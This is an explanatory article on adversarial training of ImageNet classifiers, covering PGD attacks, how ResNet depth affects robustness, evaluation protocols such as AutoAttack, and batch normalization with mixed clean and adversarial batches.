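# Network depth and adversarial training on ImageNet

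## Adversarial training, network depth and the measurement of robustness

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier on deliberately perturbed images. On ImageNet, adding layers continues to improve adversarially trained networks at depths where it barely improves ordinarily trained ones. Xie and Yuille (2019) reported this in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, where they started with a 152-layer network and went up to 638 layers.

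The version of ImageNet discussed here has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered each pixel value by at most 4 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice the change, but it reduced the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, on the validation photographs from 78.4% to 27.2%. Such changes do far more harm than random noise, even when the noise is much larger, because an attacker who has the network can compute which direction of change in each pixel does the most harm.

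Standard training means training on unperturbed images only. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed validation images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The limit ε is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

### The min-max problem

Standard training looks for network weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where x is an image and y its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

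$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of all perturbations that change no pixel value by more than ε. S can be pictured as a box around the image. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the worst point in the box, and the outer minimization is the training, which chooses weights that give even that point a low loss. If the loss is low at the worst point, it is low everywhere in the box, so no attack that stays within the limit can succeed.

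Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that improves the perturbation in small steps. To test this approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss. This is decent evidence for small images, but ImageNet networks usually take images with about fifty times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so it is again unclear how thorough the search needs to be.

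The same formula gives a reason to expect robust networks to be larger. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box around each point on the correct side of its boundary, not just the point itself, so the boundary can be much more crooked than a standard classifier's. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same architectures were accurate after standard training.

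### One training step

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, published the ImageNet training code that Xie and Yuille later used, so their procedure is the one to follow through. A training step begins with a batch of 4,096 images. For 20% of batches the search starts at the original images, and for the rest it starts at random points inside the boxes. Then comes the PGD update, 30 times over:

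$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL, computed with the weights held fixed, shows which direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the step size α, which is 1 level in this setup. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the box. With ε = 16, a pixel value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. If an update takes it to 117, the projection returns it to 116.

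After the thirtieth update, the perturbed images replace the originals but keep the correct labels, and the code takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights. It then uses the updated weights to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

The code differs from the formula only in that it picks a random wrong class for each image and lowers the loss for that class, with a minus sign in front of α and the wrong label in place of y. This usually also raises the loss for the correct label, but it is an indirect way to search for its maximum.

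Adversarial training computes each weight update at the perturbed images as if they were fixed data, although they depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which says that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at an inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to these networks, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the usual activation function, ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), is not differentiable at zero. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

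Xie and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes roughly 30 times the computation of standard training, because each weight update requires 30 gradient computations first. Their ResNet-152 took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs, compared with 38 hours for ResNet-101.

### Residual blocks and the count of layers

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced these ResNets in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They wanted to know why very deep networks trained badly. On ImageNet, their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but the optimizer did not find that solution.

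Their remedy was the residual block, which computes

$$y = F(x) + x$$

where x is now the input to the block and F is a short stack of convolutional layers. The block adds its input back to the output of the stack. To pass the input through unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. With such shortcuts the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one, 25.03% against 27.88%.

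The deeper ResNets use a "bottleneck" version of F with three convolutions. In the first group of blocks, for example, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels (the parallel feature maps that a layer outputs) to 64, a 3×3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1×1 convolution expands them back to 256. Each block therefore adds three layers. There are two more layers outside the blocks, a convolution at the start and a fully connected layer at the end that produces the 1,000 class scores, so the number in a network's name is 3 × blocks + 2.

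| Network | Residual blocks | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 3 × 16 + 2 = 50 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 3 × 33 + 2 = 101 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 3 × 50 + 2 = 152 |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 3 × 66 + 2 = 200 |
| ResNet-638 | 212 | 3 × 212 + 2 = 638 |

A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of channels in them. The parameter count, which is the number of trainable values, depends on both. The number of weights in a convolution is its kernel area times its input channels times its output channels. ResNet-101 differs from ResNet-50 only in having 17 more blocks in the third of its four groups, where each block narrows 1,024 channels to 256 and widens them again. Each of these blocks has about 1.1 million weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, according to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), so the 17 blocks bring ResNet-101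 to about 44.5 million. The computation for one image doubles, from 3.8 to 7.6 billion multiply-adds.

Adding blocks to a network increases its depth and parameter count together but leaves its width unchanged. If the deeper network is more robust, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra layers from that of the extra parameters. Widening has a similar problem, because doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights at the same depth.

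In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks to Inception v3. With adversarial training, the deeper network reached 75.7% accuracy against a one-step attack at ε = 4, compared with 74.0% for the original. Under standard training, the added blocks raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Because adding the blocks changed many things about the architecture at once, they also varied the number of channels alone, from half to twice the usual number. The adversarially trained networks gained from width as well.

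### Batch normalization

In the ResNet design a batch normalization (BN) layer follows every convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make deep networks train faster. For each channel it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+c}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

where x is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training learns the scale γ and the shift β together with the other weights, so that the layer can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss.

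During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch, over all images and all positions in each image. These batch statistics make the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. At test time, a prediction should depend on the image alone, so the layer uses running statistics, which are averages of μ and σ² collected over training.

If a channel has mean 2 and variance 4 in a training batch, batch normalization (BN) turns a value of 6 into (6 − 2)/2 = 2. If the running mean were also 2 but the running variance were 16, the same value would become 1 at test time, and the next layer would receive a different input from the one it received in training. In standard training, the batch and running statistics usually agree by the end. Adversarial training can disrupt the normalization through both the mix of images in a batch and the switch to running statistics,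 so Xie and Yuille had to address BN before they could measure the effect of depth.

### Two ways to test robustness

Most of the numbers on depth come from one of two test protocols.

Xie and Yuille, like Xie and colleagues before them, used a targeted attack at ε = 16. For each validation image, the attack picks one of the 1,000 classes at random, starts from a random point in the box, and adjusts the image to try to make the network assign it that class. PGD-10 makes 10 updates and PGD-2000 makes 2,000. The score is the share of attacked images that the network labels correctly, so any wrong label counts as an error, even if it isn't the target class.

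Later experiments mostly use ε = 4 and an untargeted attack, for which any wrong label counts as a success. Some use PGD and others use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the four are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far; they differ in the loss they try to increase. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Two of the four attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but any wrong label still counts as a success. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

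Scores from the two protocols cannot be compared directly. The limit of ε = 16 lets the attack change each pixel four times as much as ε = 4 does, which makes the test harder for the network. The random target makes it easier, because getting a network to label a beagle as a space heater is much harder than getting it to choose any wrong label, such as another breed of hound. No conversion factor exists between the two scores. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 kept 42.2% accuracy under PGD-2000 at ε = 16 in Xie and Yuille's test, and an ImageNet model that Croce and Hein examined kept 27.6% under AutoAttack at ε = 4, but these results don't show which model is more robust.

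Even within one protocol, measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. A failed attack may have missed a harmful perturbation within the allowed range, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. With too few steps, the bound can be very loose. The Inception v3 model that kept 74.0% accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 4 fell to 7.5% when Kurakin and colleagues used five steps of the same kind of attack.

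The accuracy of Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 fell more gradually, from 52.4% under PGD-10 to 43.9% under PGD-100, 42.6% under PGD-500 and 42.2% under PGD-2000. The curve had flattened by the end, as one would hope. Another of their ResNet-152s, trained on clean and adversarial images together, scored higher than this one under PGD-10 but only about half as high under PGD-2000, so a comparison based only on the shorter attack would have favored the less robust network.

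Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations, often before it finds the best perturbation, so accuracy that stops falling with more steps may still overstate robustness. They also found a problem with the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally uses. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. They retested 49 published models with AutoAttack and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. The ImageNet model with 27.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack had originally been reported at 33.38%.

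Deeper networks might be harder to attack by gradient steps without being more robust. Added layers would then appear to improve robustness under a short attack, but the gain would disappear under a longer or different one. If the attack instead overstated every network's robustness by the same amount, the gain from added layers would still be real.

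## The main experiment, from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638

Xie and Yuille suspected that ResNet-152 was still too small to fit adversarial images, so they enlarged it by adding residual blocks. They trained five ResNets, ranging from 152 to 638 layers, and attacked each with PGD runs of 10 to 2,000 steps.

### Setup and results

Each network trained for 110 epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial images only. The batch size of 4,096 and the training attack, targeted PGD-30 at ε = 16, were the same ones Xie and colleagues had used. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 35, 70 and 95. In the last 10 epochs, the BN layers used running statistics, as they do at test time. The test attack was also targeted PGD at ε = 16.

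| Network | Blocks | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 112 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 172 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 212 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 layers to 638 raised robust accuracy under PGD-2000 by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 5.1 points. Other ways of strengthening adversarial training often raise one at the expense of the other. For example, Xie and Yuille also trained ResNet-152 against PGD-5, with larger steps but otherwise the same settings. That network had 37.8% accuracy under PGD-2000 and 66.9% on clean images. Training with 30 attack steps instead of 5 thus gained 4.4 points of robust accuracy but lost 4.8 points of clean accuracy. It also takes about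 five times as much computation, since each weight update needs 31 gradient computations instead of 6. The increase in depth takes about four times as much.

ResNet-638 leads ResNet-152 by 4.8 points under PGD-10, 4.8 under PGD-100 and 4.5 under PGD-2000. This lead should shrink more as the attack gets longer if deeper networks are merely harder to attack by gradient steps. None of the five networks loses more than half a point between 500 and 2,000 steps, so more steps of the same attack are unlikely to change the results much.

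A different kind of attack might still give different results. Xie and Yuille tested the deep networks only with targeted PGD, and AutoAttack did not exist yet. Xie and colleagues had tried three other gradient attacks on their own ResNets, including one with momentum, and found PGD to be the strongest. This is only mildly reassuring, because all of these attacks would become weaker if the gradient stopped being informative. Croce and Hein later found this problem in many published defenses.

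### How fast the gain shrinks

ResNet-638 has 4.24 times as many blocks as ResNet-152, or slightly more than two doublings. The 4.5-point gain therefore works out at about 2.2 points per doubling of blocks. Dividing the gain in each step by the number of doublings in that step gives a less regular picture:

| Step | Doublings of blocks | PGD-2000 gain per doubling | PGD-10 gain per doubling | Clean gain per doubling |
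|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 to 200 layers | 0.40 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 to 338 layers | 0.76 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 338 to 518 layers | 0.62 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 518 to 638 layers | 0.30 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The PGD-2000 column is uneven, but this probably means little, because a half-point change in ResNet-200's score would bring the column's first two values much closer together. The other two columns fall steadily. Xie and colleagues provide one more comparison at the shallow end. Their adversarially trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 kept 49.7% and 52.5% accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 16, a gain of 4.7 points per doubling of depth.

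So adversarial training also has diminishing returns to depth, even per doubling. The returns are still well above zero at 638 layers, though, and nothing in the table suggests that another doubling would bring no gain.

### The standard-training control

Xie and Yuille also trained ResNets on unperturbed images to show that this need for depth is specific to adversarial training. With standard training, ResNet-152 reached 78.9% clean accuracy. ResNet-338 was only 0.5 points better, and accuracy barely changed after about 200 layers. With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy under PGD-2000 by 2.4 points.

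The half-point gain from extra depth under standard training is small, but it is probably not noise. Xie and colleagues trained the standard ResNet-152 three times and got 78.91%, 78.96% and 78.87%, a spread of less than 0.1 points.

The comparison of 2.4 points with 0.5 also does not account for how many errors each ResNet-152 made. Under PGD-2000, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 gets about 28,900 of the 50,000 validation images wrong, and ResNet-338 corrects a net 1,200 of these, or 4.2%. The ordinarily trained ResNet-152 gets about 10,550 unperturbed images wrong, and ResNet-338 corrects a net 250, or 2.4%. The adversarial gain is nearly five times the standard gain in percentage points, but less than twice as large as a share of ResNet-152's errors.

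Neither scale is the correct one. Counting errors makes sense if a network at 79% has no easy images left to get right, but it makes the adversarial gain look small because the robust network starts with so many errors. Counting correct answers gives a relative gain of 5.7% for adversarial training and 0.6% for standard training, which makes the asymmetry look larger than it does in percentage points.

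A cleaner comparison tests both kinds of network on the same unperturbed images. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy rose from 62.1% at 152 layers to 65.4% at 338, which cut their errors by 8.7%. The ordinarily trained networks' errors fell by 2.4%. The difference is large on either scale here, although the adversarially trained networks started from a much lower accuracy.

### Whether a better training recipe changes the control

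Another weakness of the control is its training recipe, which was typical of the years after 2015. Later recipes let standard training make better use of deep ResNets.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, started with a ResNet-200 that reached 79.0% after 90 epochs of standard training on 256×256-pixel images. They then changed the recipe one item at a time. A smoother learning-rate schedule raised the result to 79.3%, but extending training to 350 epochs lowered it to 78.8%. They attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the network fitted the training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

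Regularization, meaning methods that limit overfitting, did help. Bello and colleagues softened the target labels slightly (label smoothing), skipped random blocks during training (stochastic depth), distorted the training images at random (RandAugment) and randomly switched off some of the inputs to the last layer (dropout). They also averaged the weights over training and reduced weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Together with the longer training, these changes raised the same architecture's accuracy to 82.2%. Two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%.

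With this recipe and the modified architecture, accuracy continued to rise past 200 layers:

| Layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 87 million | 83.0% |
| 200 | 93 million | 83.4% |
| 270 | 130 million | 83.8% |
| 350 | 164 million | 84.0% |

The gain from 152 to 350 layers is 1.0 point, twice what Xie and Yuille found in their control over almost the same range. It removes 5.9% of the remaining errors, compared with the 4.2% of robust errors that added depth removed under adversarial training between 152 and 338 layers. The asymmetry in their main comparison therefore reverses when measured by the share of errors removed. With adversarial training, the added depth still gains more than twice as many points, and it removes a larger share of errors on clean images, 8.7%.

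Bello and colleagues used stochastic depth in the three deeper networks but not in the 152-layer one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depth. It is also not quite fair to compare standard training under a modern recipe with adversarial training under the old one, since adversarially trained networks might also gain more from depth with a better recipe. A fair comparison would use a well-tuned recipe for both, which neither experiment does.

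The result suggests a different reading of the control. Under an old recipe, an ordinarily trained deep network may stop improving because it overfits, while its extra layers could still be useful with more regularization. Adversarial training produces new perturbations of every image in every epoch, so it may protect deep networks from overfitting as heavy image distortion does. Regularization would then explain part of the difference between the two curves. Xie and Yuille instead interpret the difference as a sign that ResNet-152 underfits adversarial images. They report only validation accuracy, but accuracy on the training images would help to separate these explanations.

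Whether depth or width helps more also depends on training length. Bello and colleagues compared deeper networks (up to 400 layers) with wider ones (up to twice the usual channels) after 10, 100 and 350 epochs of standard training. At 10 epochs, wider networks were more accurate for a given training time. At 100 epochs, the better choice depended on image resolution, and at 350 epochs, deeper networks were clearly better. Xie and Yuille trained for 110 epochs, which is close to the length at which neither depth nor width was consistently better in standard training.

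Accuracy under standard training does level off eventually. In *PolyNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2016) stacked more blocks on ResNet-152 and measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They found clear gains up to ResNet-269, but going on to ResNet-500 doubled the computation and reduced the error only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Even with the better recipe, Bello and colleagues gained just 0.2 points between 270 and 350 layers, and another 0.2 between 350 and 420 layers on larger images. The depth at which extra layers stop helping depends on the recipe, and Xie and Yuille's control probably underestimates that depth.

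### Variation between training runs

Xie and Yuille report one network at each depth, without repeat runs or error bars. The three standard runs of ResNet-152 are not a good substitute, because adversarial training may vary more from run to run. The nearest thing to a measure of its variation is a test in which they trained ResNet-152 with five batch sizes and otherwise the same settings:

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | PGD-2000, ε = 16 |
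|---|---|---|
| 512 | 62.6% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 43.1% |
| 2,048 | 62.7% | 43.3% |
| 4,096 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | 61.8% | 41.9% |

The scores span 1.4 points. Some of this may be due to batch size, since the two best results come from neighboring batch sizes, and some may be chance. Either way, choices unrelated to depth can change robust accuracy by about a point. ResNet-152 trained with batches of 2,048 comes within half a point of the ResNet-200 trained with batches of 4,096.

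That is enough to make any single step in the depth series doubtful. The last step, from 518 to 638 layers, gains only 0.5 points. The finite number of validation images also adds a standard error of about 0.2 points to each score.

The overall trend is much better supported. The overall difference is more than three times the range in the batch-size test, and all five networks rank in order of depth. If depth made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, this exact order would occur once in 120 times. The order is the same on clean images and under every attack length, but these scores come from the same five networks, so they aren't independent confirmation.

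Tuning could still reduce the effect. The default batch size of 4,096 was not the best one for ResNet-152, and comparing its best result, 43.3%, with ResNet-638 at the default lowers the gain from 4.5 points to 3.4. But the deeper networks might also improve with another batch size, in which case 4.5 points would be the better estimate.

Xie and Yuille also report two different clean accuracies for ResNet-638. Their text gives 68.7%, which is 6.1 points above ResNet-152, while their full table of results gives 67.2%, which is 5.1 points above. The figures in the text imply 62.6% for ResNet-152, but the table has 62.1%, so a single mistyped digit does not explain the mismatch. The text may describe an earlier set of runs. The table is the better source because it lists every network under every attack, but clean accuracy rises with depth in both sets of numbers.

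### Parameters and the placement of the blocks

Xie and Yuille did not train a wider ResNet-152 with as many parameters as their deeper networks, so their experiment cannot show that depth is the best way to make a network larger.

The number of parameters in the extra layers depends on which groups the blocks were added to. The network has four groups of blocks, and the number of channels doubles from one group to the next. A block needs about the same computation in any group, but it has about four times as many weights as a block in the previous group.

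In the standard layouts listed by Bello and colleagues, ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks in its four groups, and ResNet-200 has 3, 24, 36 and 3. All 16 extra blocks are in the second group, where a block has only about 0.28 million weights. If Xie and Yuille used this layout, going from 152 to 200 layers added 32% more blocks but only about 7% more parameters (4.5 million on top of about 60 million). Robust accuracy under PGD-2000 rose by 1.6 points. This weakly suggests that the extra layers, or the extra computation, matter more than the parameter count, but there was only one training run at each depth, and the gain is about as large as the range in the batch-size test.

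Xie and Yuille do not give the layout of the three deepest networks. ResNet-638 has 146 more blocks than ResNet-200, which would add about 41 million parameters if they were all in the second group and about 163 million if they were all in the third. Between these two cases, ResNet-638 could have 105 to 227 million parameters, roughly 1.8 to 3.8 times as many as ResNet-152. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the layout, and the guess could affect the result, because Bello and colleagues found that in standard training, adding blocks to the earlier groups limits overfitting.

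Robustness depends on what the blocks compute as well as how many there are. Xie and colleagues added four "denoising" blocks to ResNet-152. In the best version, each block computes a weighted average of the features at all positions in the image for every position, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds it to the input. These four blocks raised robust accuracy under PGD-2000 at ε = 16 from 39.2% to 42.6%. This 3.4-point gain is larger than the 2.4 points Xie and Yuille gained from the 62 ordinary blocks between ResNet-152 and ResNet-338, though Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 started higher because of the running statistics.

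Extra parameters do not explain that gain. Xie and colleagues also tried blocks that contained only the 1×1 convolution, without the averaging. These had the same number of parameters as several of the denoising versions, but gave lower robust accuracy than any of them. Adding four ordinary bottleneck blocks also helped, but less than adding four denoising blocks of any kind. In standard training, none of these additions changed accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. So adversarial training can also benefit from structural changes that barely affect standard training, and adding depth alone is a fairly inefficient way to get the same gain.

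### Cost and replication

Xie and colleagues reported training times of 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, which allow a rough estimate for ResNet-638. If training time is proportional to the number of blocks, ResNet-638 would take 52 × 212/50, or about 220 hours. A straight line through both reported times gives a lower estimate of about 185 hours, because it treats about 11 hours as fixed and adds only about 0.82 hours per block.

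| Network | Estimated hours on 128 GPUs | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52 (reported) | 6,700 |
| ResNet-200 | 65–69 | 8,300–8,800 |
| ResNet-338 | 103–116 | 13,200–14,900 |
| ResNet-518 | 152–179 | 19,500–22,900 |
| ResNet-638 | 185–220 | 23,700–28,200 |

The deepest network would therefore have occupied the whole cluster for eight or nine days, and all five networks together for more than three weeks. These estimates assume that each GPU could still process 32 images at a time. A network has to keep its layers' outputs in memory to compute gradients, so the 638-layer network may have needed fewer images per GPU or some recomputation, and the true training time may be longer.

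The lack of error bars is understandable given how much compute the runs take. That may also be why no other group seems to have published a repeat of the runs beyond 152 layers. There is some independent support at smaller depths. HyperAI's leaderboard *Adversarial Defense On Imagenet Non Targeted* lists three networks from *Adversarial Training for Free!*, a paper on a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Their robust accuracy is 31.8% for ResNet-50, 34.3% for ResNet-101 and 36.0% for ResNet-152, or about 2.6 points per doubling of blocks. The leaderboard does not give ε or the number of attack steps, so the accuracy levels are not comparable with Xie and Yuille's, and the series stops at the depth where theirs begins.

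The control would take far less computation to repeat, because standard training needs about one thirtieth as much as adversarial training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-638 would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours with the same number of epochs, or about 3,000 with the 350 epochs of the newer recipe. Even 3,000 is less than half the GPU-hours needed to adversarially train a single ResNet-152.

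## Batch normalization with clean and adversarial images in one batch

All five networks in the depth series trained on adversarial images only. Xie and Yuille chose this setup after earlier runs in which ResNet-152 lost much of its robustness when the training batches included clean images. They attributed this drop to batch normalization (BN). The same drop appeared in later experiments, but those results suggest a different main cause.

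### Removing the clean images

In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a form of adversarial training in which every image enters the batch twice, once clean and once perturbed, and both versions count equally in the loss. Xie and Yuille took this as their baseline, with the same training attack as in the depth runs (targeted PGD-30 at ε = 16). They then kept all the adversarial images and removed more and more of the clean ones. The test attack was again targeted PGD at ε = 16:

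| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Removing all the clean images raised robust accuracy under PGD-2000 from 20.9% to 39.2%, and it lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points.

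The fully mixed network is more accurate than the network trained without clean images by 3.7 points under PGD-10 and 3 points under PGD-20, but it is less accurate under PGD-100. Between 500 and 2,000 steps it loses another 5.7 points, while the other network loses 0.4. Its true robust accuracy is therefore probably well below 20.9%, which would make the gap between the two networks wider than 18.3 points.

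As the number of clean images falls, accuracy under PGD-2000 (last column) first drops to 15.3% and then recovers. It is hard to tell whether the dip is real, because each row is a single run and accuracies were still falling when the attack stopped. The harm from even a few clean images is clearer, since keeping 20% of them lowers accuracy by 7.1 points.

The mixed network also depends heavily on the strength of the training attack. These are robust accuracies under PGD-2000 at ε = 16 for ResNet-152s that trained against shorter and shorter attacks (the last column is for a remedy described below):

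| Training attack | Adversarial images only | Clean and adversarial | Clean and adversarial, mixture BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| PGD-20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| PGD-10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| PGD-5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

The mixed network trained against PGD-5 has 41.5% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.2% under PGD-100. Training seems to have made harmful perturbations harder to find in a few steps, but not to have removed them. Without clean images, the same reduction in PGD steps during training lowers accuracy by only 3.3 points.

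Xie and Yuille also tried adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had introduced. Logits are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and the method adds a penalty when the clean and perturbed versions of an image get different logits. It raised the mixed network's accuracy under PGD-2000 only from 20.9% to 23.0%. Even 23.0% was surprising, because Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had attacked the original version and reported 0%. With settings close to the original ones, Xie and Yuille got 2.1%. They then changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the number of GPUs and the starting point of the attack, but never got above 3.3%. Training with PGD-30 instead of PGD-10 accounted for the remaining 19.7 points, from 3.3% to 23.0%.

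### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, or domains. Adversarial images produce noisier feature maps, and several groups had built classifiers that could tell adversarial images from clean ones. A batch normalization layer that receives both kinds in one batch computes a single mean and variance for the mixture, and these may fit neither kind.

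An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that in one channel the clean images have mean 0 and variance 1, the adversarial images have mean 1 and variance 4, and the batch contains equal numbers of both. The variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances plus the variance between the two means:

$$\mu = \frac{0+1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad \sigma^{2} = \frac{1+4}{2} + \frac{(0-0.5)^{2}+(1-0.5)^{2}}{2} = 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75$$

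After normalization, the clean values have mean −0.30 and variance 0.36, and the adversarial values have mean 0.30 and variance 1.45. With separate statistics, both would have mean 0 and variance 1. The layer has only one learned scale γ and one learned shift β, so it cannot correct both sets of values. The clean values would need γ = 1.66 and β = 0.5, while the adversarial values would need γ = 0.83 and β = −0.25.

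The hypothesis explains why the mixed network would do worse in general, but not why it does well under PGD-10 and fails only under longer attacks.

### Mixture BN and group normalization

If mixed statistics cause the failure, a network that avoids them should stay robust even with clean images in its training data. Xie and Yuille tested this with mixture BN, which Xie, Tan and colleagues had developed to improve clean accuracy. Clean and adversarial images pass through the same convolutional filters in separate batches, but each kind has its own BN layers, with separate means, variances, scales and shifts.

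With the BN layers for adversarial images, robust accuracy was 38.3% under PGD-2000, almost as high as after training without clean images. It fell by only 0.5 points between PGD-500 and PGD-2000. With the BN layers for clean images, clean accuracy was 79.3%, 0.4 points higher than with standard training. The same filters can therefore support either robustness or high clean accuracy, depending on which BN layers the network uses.

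In practice, a user has to choose between the two sets of BN layers without knowing whether an image is adversarial. The safe choice is the adversarial set, which has 64.4% clean accuracy. That is only 2.1 points better than training without clean images, so mixture BN helps little when the user wants one network for all images.

Group normalization avoids this choice because it computes a mean and variance within groups of each image's channels, so no image affects the normalization of another. Xie and Yuille replaced every BN layer with group normalization and trained on the full mixture. Clean accuracy was 67.5%, 5.2 points higher than for the BN network trained only on adversarial images. Robust accuracy under PGD-2000 was 39.0%, 0.2 points lower than for that network.

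Xie and Yuille found that, at ε = 8, a network with ordinary BN could stay robust under long attacks even when its training batches mixed clean and adversarial images, but they give no figures. Other groups had reported the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler datasets leave a smaller gap between the clean and adversarial domains.

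### Separate statistics or separate scale and shift

Mixture BN changes two things at once. It gives clean and adversarial images separate statistics, and it also gives them separate scales and shifts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two changes one at a time ("dual BN" is another name for mixture BN). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with clean and adversarial images counting equally, using PGD-10 as the training attack, and tested with PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Where a network had two sets of statistics or parameters, the figures here are for the adversarial set:

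| What clean and adversarial images have separately | ε | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BN) | 8 | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Statistics | 8 | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |
| Scale and shift | 8 | 81.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Both (mixture BN) | 8 | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Nothing (ordinary BN) | 16 | 93.7% | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| Statistics | 16 | 55.9% | 21.9% | 10.6% |
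| Scale and shift | 16 | 60.0% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Both (mixture BN) | 16 | 61.8% | 31.7% | 23.1% |

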